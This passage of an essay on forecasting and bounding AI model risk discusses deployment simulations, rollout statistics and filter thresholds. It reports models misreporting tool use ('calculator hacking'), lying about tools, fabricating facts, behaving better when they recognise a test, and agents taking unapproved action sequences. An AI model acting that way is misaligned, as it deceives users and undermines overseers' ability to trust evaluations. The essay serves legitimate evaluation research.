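"Calculator hacking" is when a model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had performed a search. The forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Anyone relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but it tripled.

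To compare the methods formally, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual result. If a method forecasts a rate of *p*, and the graders mark *K* out of *N* replies, its loss is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*.

A lower loss is better. This rule penalises a forecast of nearly zero heavily if the behaviour then turns out to be fairly common.

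By this measure, the simulation did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. It had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, and a test of whether it was better found no statistically significant advantage (*p* = 0.6567). Misbehaviour was often about as frequent in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2, so assuming no change was hard to beat. The simulation's forecast was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine.

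A few common behaviours also dominate the average. Fabricated facts alone contributed enough loss to turn the total against the simulation, and lying about tools contributed almost as much in its favour. Researchers register their tests in advance to rule out choices such as treating fabricated facts as an exception to make the method look better.

When deciding whether to release a model, the size of the forecast errors matters more than which method does best on average. Suppose a developer will release a model only if some harmful behaviour occurs in fewer than 50 of every 100,000 replies, and the simulation predicts 40. If that forecast is off by a factor of 1.5, the true figure could be as low as 27 or as high as 60, and half of all forecasts have larger errors than that. The forecast is a reason to examine the behaviour more closely, but it would be a weak basis for passing the model.

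### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people have different conversations with the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these sources with three comparisons:

| Comparison | What differs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4 → 5.4 with real GPT-5.4 use | The environment | Error from the simulation |
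| 5.4 → 5.2 with 5.4 → 5.4 | The conversations | Error from changed traffic |
| 5.4 → 5.2 with real GPT-5.4 use | Both | The full forecast error |

In the 5.4 → 5.4 test, GPT-5.4 continues real conversations that people had with GPT-5.4. If it misbehaves at a different rate than it did in deployment, the conversations can't be the cause. When the conversations and the simulation both introduce errors, those errors can partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation was realistic.

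The environment caused most of the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated replies with different software from the software that serves users, and they have since corrected this. That is encouraging, because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. But the developer can diagnose these errors only after release, when users have had conversations with the new model.

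Traffic also changes while a model stays in service. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI updated its standing instructions to the models during these periods, so changes in user behaviour may not explain all of the variation. The researchers concluded that they should probably have used only the most recent conversations. Because of this variation, a fall in live misbehaviour metrics just after a launch may have little to do with the new model.

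### Why the graders have to stay fixed

If the developer changed its graders between the forecast and the check, it could not tell whether the model had changed or only the measurement. For example, a grader might find 60 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies before release. After release, the team decides that sarcasm should no longer count, and the rate falls to 45. The new definition may be better, but the team cannot tell whether users are receiving less abuse without also applying the new grader to the old replies.

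Freezing the graders also makes it harder to explain away a bad result, because the team commits to the graders, the list of categories and the scoring rule before it knows which choices would make the result look better.

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. They changed neither the categories nor the tests, and nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The team therefore made the published forecasts without seeing the results, but not entirely before deployment. OpenAI's announcement describes them only as pre-registered.

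Someone deciding in March whether to release GPT-5.4 could have used only the March forecasts, which did not significantly beat either baseline (*p* = 0.64 against unchanged rates and 0.13 against Challenging Prompts). The April forecasts did better, with *p*-values of 0.20 and 0.006. The researchers later found two mistakes in the baselines, both of which had favoured their method. One was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7. With the corrections, the values became 0.66 and 0.047. They don't treat even the 0.047 as confirmation, because they found and corrected the mistakes after seeing the results. They published all three versions, so readers can see how much the conclusion depended on the inputs.

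A frozen grader can still be wrong. If it misses a third of the harassment both before and after release, the forecast can match the later measurement exactly even though both are too low. Williams and colleagues validated their graders, but in some categories the graders rely on the model's written reasoning. For example, a grader can recognise an invented fact more easily if the model has written that it doesn't know the answer. Future models' reasoning may contain less of this evidence, and the measured rate could then fall without any improvement in behaviour.

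### When a model recognises a test

Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was in a test and misbehaved more, so some of its good behaviour had apparently depended on recognising the test. OpenAI also accepts that such awareness has already affected the results of alignment evaluations.

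To measure this awareness in GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model to classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the material from every group of traditional tests as a test, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The traditional tests often contained obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

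They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in two groups of alignment tests. The rate of "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might oversee or judge the model, was 0.12% in real use and as high as 76% in the alignment tests. On all three measures, the simulation's results were within a factor of 2.6 of those from real use.

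This is good evidence that the simulation gives GPT-5.2 few of the usual clues. It is weaker evidence about future models, which might notice smaller differences or notice them without writing anything down.

Models do not always behave better in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how six models, acting as agents, respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for models that most often misunderstood what the test was about.

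Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Saying only that the task was a test made no significant difference to the success rate. Describing the test's purpose shifted the rate substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. A model's beliefs about what the examiner wants may therefore affect its behavior more than knowing that it is being tested. A test used as a gate can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so a reviewer can't correct for the error by always subtracting a little from a good score.

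### Simulating the tools an agent uses

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the agent reads and changes things outside the conversation. The developer can't easily recreate every file and website as it was at the time. It also can't run an unreleased agent on live systems, because the agent might cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools. When the agent issued a command, the simulator produced the response the real tool would probably have given. They tried it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent, Codex. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at that moment, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

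They then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulation had all of it, almost the 50% expected from guessing. But GPT-5.4 was also the simulator, and the researchers had spent eight rounds adjusting the instructions for both roles. A different model, or an engineer who knew the code, might still notice flaws in the simulated sessions.

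A more direct check compared rates of misbehaviour. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the original sessions, just about within the margin of error. The same method predicted that its successor, GPT-5.5, would misbehave more in most categories. Developers could use such a warning before letting staff use a model, when they otherwise have little evidence from realistic work.

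### Testing with public conversations

Only the developer has its users' private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat these tests exactly. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose participants received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to share what they wrote. When they started from 100,000 of these conversations, the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

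That average is surprisingly good for such old data, but the predictions were much weaker for behavior connected with agents. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. People now use models for long tasks that hardly appear in WildChat.

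Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulating high-stakes misbehaviour, the two rankings were almost identical. Ordinary conversations may therefore reveal something about rarer and more serious failures. But Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the rankings may also match because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary failures too. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model, o3, barely changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out a bias both judges share.

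### Failures that replays are likely to miss

The automated audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one success, a retrospective test on GPT-5.1 showing that it would have found calculator hacking before release. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and an audit of roughly 700,000 real conversations found none. But that conclusion assumes that the audit notices every new behaviour that appears at least ten times. One retrospective discovery of a fairly common fault is weak evidence that it does.

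Any random sample can miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear among a million replays. Developers could include more of the conversations that seem likely to cause trouble, then correct the estimated rate for the oversampling. This would still miss dangers from a new ability, because no old conversation would prompt the model to use it. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) therefore treats deployment simulation as one method among several, alongside fixed tests for known risks, monitoring of models in training and use, and deliberate attempts to provoke failures.

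Failures that build up over many steps are also hard to catch by checking one reply at a time. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues gained little accuracy by simulating several turns of a chat, but an agent that works for days has far more chances to go wrong. During limited use of its long-running model, OpenAI saw sequences of actions that it would not have approved as a whole, although each step could look acceptable. OpenAI later replayed some of those sessions to test new safeguards, but it could not perfectly rebuild the original environment or guarantee that the model would attempt the same thing again. A replay without incident may therefore mean that the safeguards worked, or only that the model acted differently.

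## What a limited rollout can and cannot detect

A replay can't show how people react to a new system, so at some point the developer has to let some people use it. A limited rollout gives good evidence about anything that happens often. Its evidence about rare harm depends mostly on the number of cases, and the developer can work out how many are needed with a short calculation.

### The rule of three

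Suppose an AI system has handled *n* cases without causing harm. Its true rate of harm may still be above zero, and the developer wants to know how high it could plausibly be. Assume that each case causes harm with the same probability *p*, independently of the others.

1. The chance that one case causes no harm is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* cases cause none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
2. To find the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance, set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3.
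3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

When no harm has appeared in *n* cases, the rule of three gives 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm. If the true rate were higher, at least one harm would have appeared more than 95% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who read about, or have themselves had, a complication rate of zero. The rule works well for more than about 30 cases.

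Utah's acne pilot loosens its human checks after 100 patients and again after 500. If none of the first 100 patients is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without harm, it could still be as high as 0.6%. A mistake the system makes in 1% of prescriptions has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first 100.

As long as a physician must approve every prescription, an unharmed patient is evidence about the physician and the AI together. To bound the AI's own rate of harm, the state would have to count the harmful prescriptions that the AI proposed and the physician stopped.

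To claim with 95% confidence that a harm occurs no more than once in 100,000 uses, a developer needs about 300,000 uses with no harm observed. If one harmful case appears, the requirement rises to about 474,000 uses. Both figures assume that reviewers recognise every harmful case. If they recognise only half, the developer needs twice as many uses.

The cases must be independent too. If 3,000 people each use a system 100 times, the developer has 300,000 cases from only 3,000 people. A fault that affects one person in 10,000, perhaps because of an unusual medical condition, would probably affect none of them.

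The upper bound is easy to misuse as an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because its pessimism compounds when people combine several risks. Suppose a developer tracks ten kinds of harm and sees none of them in 500 cases. Adding ten bounds of 0.6% gives 6%, but the bound for all ten together is still 0.6%, since none of the 500 cases involved any of them. Comparing bounds can also mislead. A new system with 500 clean cases has a bound ten times as high as an old one with 5,000, only because the new system has had less use.

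### Why ratings give an answer long before harm does

Developers usually want to know whether a new version is worse than the old one, and this takes even more data than bounding a rate. A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real difference, so a test with 80% power would detect the difference four times out of five.

Suppose the developer gives the old and new versions to equal groups and tests for a change in the harmful direction, with a 5% chance of a false detection and 80% power. If the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about

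6.2 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

cases. The 6.2 comes from the chosen error rate and power. When a rare harm doubles from *p* to 2*p*, the formula simplifies to roughly 18.6/*p*, so a harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many cases.

| Change to detect | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Positive ratings fall from 70% to 68% | 6,600 |
| Harm doubles from 1 in 100 | 1,800 |
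| Harm doubles from 1 in 1,000 | 18,500 |
| Harm doubles from 1 in 100,000 | 1.9 million |

A developer needs about 280 times as many cases to detect a doubling of serious harm from 1 in 100,000 as to detect a two-point fall in ratings that few users would notice, even though the doubling might be a scandal.

A very large control group helps a little because it leaves almost no doubt about the old version's rate. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, 1% of them use the new version, and one in 20 users leaves a rating. The developer could detect the fall in ratings in about a week, but detecting the doubling of harm would take about four months. After two weeks, the expected number of harmful cases from the new version would be 2.8 instead of 1.4, a difference too small to detect reliably.

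A small rollout mostly detects common events, such as crashes, slow replies and annoyed users. For instance, OpenAI's user tests of a GPT-4o update in 2025 looked good shortly before the company had to withdraw it. If a report on a two-week canary finds "no significant difference in serious incidents", the result is hard to interpret without knowing how large a difference had to be for the test to detect it.

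### How far a driverless car has to drive

Self-driving cars are a practical example of this arithmetic because companies can count both miles and crashes. Kalra and Paddock calculated in the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had covered about 1.3 million miles since 2009.

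A real fleet would eventually have a fatal crash, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive to measure its rate of fatal crashes or to prove an improvement.

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
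| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

"Driving to Safety", a RAND report on autonomous vehicles, concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release and would need other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies. Smaller improvements take more miles to prove, and showing that a fleet had 5% fewer deaths than human drivers would take 215 billion miles.

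Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has roughly the mileage in the first cell of that table. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes involving a serious injury or death over that distance. Its cars had about three, or 95% fewer. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury.

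As the power calculation predicts, Waymo's researchers detected a large overall improvement before they could compare types of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of driverless and human crashes, reports that they found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles. By 56.7 million miles, they could divide the crashes into 11 types and show, for instance, that collisions between vehicles at intersections had fallen the most. The first result needed only a few million miles because an improvement that large takes far less data to detect than the 20% improvement Kalra and Paddock used as an example.

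Waymo still does not have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. At the 2024 national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 3.3 deaths over Waymo's distance, so even a fleet with no deaths would only just reach significance. The national rate is also a rough benchmark, so the 275 million miles are best read as an order of magnitude. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, object that studies such as RAND's count people killed instead of vehicles involved in fatal crashes, which makes the figures hard to compare with those of a single fleet.

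The rule of three also helps check Waymo's results city by city. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. With no serious crashes, the upper bound on the crash rate is 0.35 per million miles, while the human benchmark there is 0.22, so the Atlanta figures alone can't rule out that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. In Los Angeles, where Waymo also reports a 100% reduction, the cars have driven 67 million miles. The upper bound there is about 0.04 against a human benchmark of 0.15, which is strong evidence that the cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

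Waymo made these comparisons itself, although it publishes the data and has had its methods peer-reviewed. They leave out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. But the reduction in injuries is too large for modest errors in the human benchmark to explain.

A bigger difficulty for staged deployment is that the total combines many software versions. Waymo added roughly 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, a single version would need about 16 months to accumulate 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo would probably have replaced it by then. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, acknowledge that a version may never accumulate enough miles for a rigorous test. The total shows that the company's process has produced safe cars so far. Waymo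 decides whether to release the next version using a safety case, a structured argument that draws on simulation and other tests as well as miles driven.

### Checking the same comparison every day

People want to look at the data as they accumulate, but an ordinary statistical test keeps its stated error rate only if the developer uses it once.

Suppose a new version is exactly as safe as the old one, and each day the developer compares them on all the data collected so far, using a test with a 5% chance of a false detection. The probability of at least one false detection grows with each test, to about 19% after ten equally spaced tests and about 25% after 20. If each test used only new data, the probability after 20 tests would be 64%. It is lower here because the tests share data.

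Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe how this happened at Netflix. The company's canary system used tests designed for a single analysis, but engineers ran them repeatedly to find faults early, since every extra hour exposes more customers to a faulty release. Running the tests repeatedly produced a stream of false detections that could block good releases and waste people's time.

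For an AI rollout, peeking in the other direction is more dangerous. A team that checks the results every day and expands the rollout on the first day the new version looks safe gives an unsafe version many chances to pass. Trying many threshold settings and keeping the one with the best result creates a similar problem. Scanlon and colleagues warn that researchers with plenty of data could wait until a favourable result becomes significant and then publish only that result. They recommend choosing the period of analysis before looking at the results.

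A sequential test allows the developer to look at the results as often as it likes. Many newer sequential tests use e-values. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of changes in statistical practice, explains an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against the assumption of no difference.

Suppose a developer randomly gives half its users the new version and records only harmful events. The developer keeps a score that starts at 1, rises by a third whenever a harmful event comes from the new version, and falls by a third whenever one comes from the old version. If the versions are equally safe, each event is equally likely to raise or lower the score, so its expected value stays at 1 and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The developer can therefore check the score after every event and stop the rollout if it reaches 20, with no more than a 5% chance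 of a false detection over the whole rollout.

A sequential test can stop a disastrous release quickly. If every harmful event came from the new version, the test would stop the release after 11 events. If the new version had only doubled the rate of harm, the test would need about 55 events on average, roughly the same as the 56 needed by an ordinary test that checks the data only once. Sequential tests solve the problem of repeated checking, but they still need many uses to detect a doubling of a rare harm. If the harm starts at 1 in 100,000 uses, 55 events would take nearly four million uses across both groups.

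*Sequential Randomization Tests Using e-values* (2025) develops a test for clinical trials that uses only the harmful events, without counting the patients who were unharmed. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) takes a similar approach to error counts in canary releases.

Lindon and colleagues' test compares the whole range of outcomes instead of the average. At Netflix, the average wait before a video starts could stay the same while a few customers waited much longer, which the engineers consider a severe fault. An AI system would have the same problem if its worst answers got worse while its typical answers stayed the same. The test also stops once it has shown that any remaining difference between the versions is too small to matter. Without this rule, a test of two equally good versions could run forever.

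The best method depends on how often people will look at the data. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, 2026) compared several methods in simulated trials. Group-sequential tests, which divide the permitted error among a few planned looks, had more power than e-values, but e-values had more power under continuous monitoring. A developer that holds monthly gate reviews could therefore plan its looks in advance and use a group-sequential test, while one that watches a live dashboard would do better with e-values.

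The guarantee holds only when its assumptions are met. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tested such methods on real streams of forecasts, where successive results depend on one another in ways that violate those assumptions. One type of detector raised an alarm in all 135 runs, at every threshold tested. The study recommends running the finished test on data with no known fault and reporting how often it raises an alarm. In a rollout, a developer could do this by comparing the old version with itself. The study also found that the automatic response to the alarms caused damage, so the developer should work out how much harm a mistaken rollback would do before automating rollbacks.

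### How fast to expand

Many companies expand a rollout on a fixed timetable that doesn't depend on what happens during the rollout. Apple, for example, lets app developers phase in an update over seven days.

Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, instead choose the size of each stage from the results so far. The developer first sets a budget, meaning the total harm it is willing to cause during the rollout, and the probability with which it will tolerate exceeding that budget. Then, before each stage, the procedure is as follows:

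1. Estimate how much better or worse the new version is, and how uncertain that estimate is.
2. Estimate how much of the budget the earlier stages have used.
3. Find the largest group for which the chance of exceeding the budget stays within the tolerance for this stage.
4. Release to that group, up to half of all users, or to nobody if even a small group would be too risky.

Each stage's tolerance has to fit within the overall one. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of exceeding the budget over ten stages, each stage can have about a 0.5% chance.

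Li and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations of a ten-stage rollout for each of several patterns of results. With a tolerance of 5%, the rollouts exceeded the budget about 1.2% of the time in four of the five patterns, which suggests that the method is somewhat cautious. In the fifth, the new version became steadily worse from stage to stage, and the method failed to control the risk because it based each new group's size on earlier, better results. They also applied the method to a six-stage release at LinkedIn, using simulated individuals because the real records were private. LinkedIn's staff had chosen their schedule without a formal budget, but it roughly matched one that the method produced when it reserved part of the budget for later stages.

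This is a sensible way to limit common, measurable losses, but I would be an odd choice of method for rare catastrophes.

It suits them badly because a harm that has not yet occurred contributes nothing to the estimates. The early results would then show no effect and no variation, and the calculation would favour rapid expansion unless the developer had started from cautious assumptions. The budget is also a net total, so small benefits to thousands of users could offset a serious injury to one.

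Under the rule of three, the rate of harm after *n* cases without harm could be as high as 3/*n*, so a next stage with *m* cases could be expected to cause up to 3*m*/*n* harms. That is up to six harms if the next stage is twice as large as the harm-free record and up to 30 if it is ten times as large, whether the record is 100 cases or 100,000. A developer that could not accept 30 harms should expand more slowly or find other evidence first.

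### What more cases of the same kind cannot repair

All these calculations assume that later cases will resemble earlier ones. When they don't, a larger sample only makes the estimate more precise for cases like the earlier ones.

Early users are often unusual. Waymo's first driverless operations in San Francisco were in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. Scanlon and colleagues report that after the commercial launch, the cars spent more time in dense areas, and the human crash rate for the places they drove was more than 30% above the county average. Without adjusting for this change, a company could have expected the good early record to continue, or later concluded that its software was getting worse. A randomly chosen canary group is representative of current users, but it can't include people who have not signed up yet.

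Some harm takes time to appear. Studies of Waymo that use insurance claims have to wait longer than studies that use crash reports, because people need time to file claims. Similarly, a programmer might accept insecure code from an AI system today that an intruder exploits next year. If a harm takes three months to appear, only cases at least three months old count towards *n*. A developer with 300,000 clean cases from the past month would have no evidence about that harm.

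Other harms appear only at scale. Li and colleagues make the usual A/B testing assumption that the version one user gets has no effect on anyone else. But if an AI system helps people write job applications, the letters may stand out when 1% of applicants use it, while employers may stop reading them once everyone uses it and thousands of similar letters arrive. Effects on other people can also hide harm in a small rollout. If the new version makes it easier to produce convincing scams, the victims may be spread evenly across users of the old and new versions, so comparing the two groups would show no difference. Releasing to one whole city or school at a time would reveal some of these effects, though it leaves fewer independent groups to compare.

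Attackers can choose when to act. Someone who has found a way past a filter gains little from using it on a version that reaches 1% of users, and doing so gives the developer a chance to fix the flaw. After general release, the same method works everywhere, and the attacker can post it online for others to copy. The rate of harm could then go from zero to thousands of cases a day, and the developer could not have predicted this from honest users' requests in the earlier stages, however many there were. For this kind of harm, a developer will usually learn more by paying a few skilled people to attack the system than by collecting another million ordinary requests. The developer also needs to keep monitoring the system, and stay able to roll it back, well after general release.

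## How moving a decision threshold trades one error for another

When a new release draws too many complaints, moving a decision threshold is easier and less drastic than rolling the release back, because an engineer can change one number without retraining the model. But a new threshold only changes which mistakes the system makes, and doesn't make it any better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones.

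### Why one threshold cannot reduce both errors

Suppose a filter flags every request that scores at least 0.6, and an engineer raises the threshold to 0.8. The filter then stops flagging requests that score at least 0.6 but less than 0.8. This reduces false alarms by the number of harmless requests in that range, but it also increases missed harms by the number of harmful ones. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect, so moving it can't reduce both kinds of error at once.

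To reduce both false alarms and missed harm, the developer needs scores that separate harmful requests from harmless ones more cleanly, which takes a better model or more information about each request. For example, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its safeguards passed almost every biology question to an older, less capable model, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The company accepted many false alarms. It later rewrote its classifier's rules for separating permitted content from risky content, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer handovers in testing. A rewritten classifier can raise fewer false alarms without missing more harm, but a higher threshold on the old classifier could also have cut handovers by 85%, so that figure alone is not evidence about missed harm.

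### The cost rule

The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, C_FA the loss from a false alarm and C_MH the loss from a missed harm. Assume that correct decisions cause no loss.

1. If the filter flags the request, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FA.
2. If the filter lets the request through, the expected cost is *p* × C_MH.
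3. Flagging is therefore at least as good when (1 − *p*) × C_FA ≤ *p* × C_MH.
4. Rearranging gives *p* ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_MH).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this rule. If the two errors are equally bad, the filter should flag a request only when it is at least as likely to be harmful as harmless. If a missed harm is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should flag anything with at least a 1 in 31 chance of being harmful, or about 3.2%. Most flags near that threshold will be mistaken, but flagging those requests is still the right choice. The badness of an error can be measured in money, wasted time or the severity of an illness.

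When the harm from an error varies from case to case, the threshold should vary too. In Elkan's example of card fraud, refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudster gains it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, while approving an honest one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud reaches 3.8%, but a $100 payment only at 15.5%. An AI developer has a similar reason to set a lower refusal threshold for requests that might help someone grow a pathogen than for requests that might produce an insult.

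### The filter at a higher threshold

In the earlier example, a filter scores a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Suppose engineers raise its threshold so that it flags 150 requests instead of 1,080.

| | Original threshold | Raised threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Requests flagged | 1,080 | 150 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 80 | 50 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 100 |
| Missed harms | 20 | 50 |
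| Precision | 7.4% | 33% |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| Overall error rate | 0.102% | 0.015% |

After the change, the filter misses 30 more harmful requests a day, or about 11,000 more a year. A dashboard that shows only precision and overall error would show only improvement, because precision has more than quadrupled and the error rate has fallen by 85%. The filter would also easily pass a gate that allowed no more than 500 false alarms a day.

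The change removes 900 false alarms but adds 30 missed harms. It is worthwhile only if 30 × C_MH is less than 900 × C_FA, so a missed harm must be less than 30 times as bad as a false alarm. The cost rule gives the same figure. Of the 930 requests that lost their flags, 30 were harmful, or 1 in 31, and 1/31 is the rule's threshold when a missed harm is exactly 30 times as bad as a false alarm.

The total daily cost, counted in false alarms, shows how much the choice depends on this ratio:

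| Cost of one missed harm | Original threshold | Raised threshold | Filter switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 1,020 | 150 | 100 |
| 10 false alarms | 1,200 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 30 false alarms | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,000 |
| 100 false alarms | 3,000 | 5,100 | 10,000 |

The row that gives both errors equal weight is equivalent to the overall error rate, so a team that tunes its filter to minimise overall error treats a missed harm as no worse than a false alarm.

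When one missed harm is as bad as 30 false alarms, the two thresholds are equally good, but one between them would probably be better than either. If the scores rank requests well, requests scoring just below the higher threshold are more likely to be harmful than those just above the lower one, so the filter should keep flagging the former and stop flagging the latter.

Developers seldom know precisely how much harm each error does, but they can use the break-even point to reasonably debate whether stopping one more harmful request justifies wrongly blocking 30 others. Many would say no for spam, but most would probably say yes for instructions that could help someone kill. In that case, the higher threshold would be a mistake despite its better dashboard metrics.

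### Scores that are not probabilities

The cost rule applies to probabilities, and a score of 0.6 doesn't necessarily mean a 60% chance of harm. Scores are calibrated if they match the real frequencies, so that 60% of the requests that score 0.6 are harmful, for example. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that the cost rule gives the lowest expected cost when the decision-maker has only a calibrated score to use. A developer with calibrated scores can also calculate a new threshold when the costs change, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains, instead of finding one by trial and error.

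Poor calibration can eliminate the benefit of a well-chosen threshold. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a medical example in which missing a patient with the disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the best threshold is a probability of one in three. Using this threshold instead of the usual one in two reduces the expected loss by 17.4%. The reduction comes from a group of patients who each have a 40% chance of having the disease. An overconfident model, which pushes probabilities towards zero and one, puts their chance at 22.9%, so they fall below the threshold and the entire reduction is lost.

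Some badly calibrated models still rank cases in roughly the right order, and for these Elkan recommends finding the threshold from data. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes a simple way to do this, which is to add up the errors at each possible threshold on a set of labelled cases, weighting each error by its seriousness, and choose the threshold with the lowest total. The labelled cases have to include some with low scores, or the calculation will leave out most of the missed harms.

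Calibration can also fail when the users change. Elkan proved a formula for correcting a probability when harmful cases become more or less common but otherwise look the same. If the share of harmful requests in the filter example rose from one in 10,000 to one in 100, a request with the same score would go from a 3.2% chance of being harmful to a 77% chance. A threshold that a developer chose while only vetted businesses used the system could therefore be much too high for the general public.

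### Who bears each error

The cost rule adds up costs that often fall on different people. A customer who runs into a false alarm knows about it and can complain or leave. Axios's *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, who said the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safety interventions. Anthropic had said that its safeguards began conservatively and that it was working to improve them. Someone who loses money to a scam that a filter missed may not know an AI system was involved, so the developer is less likely to hear from them.

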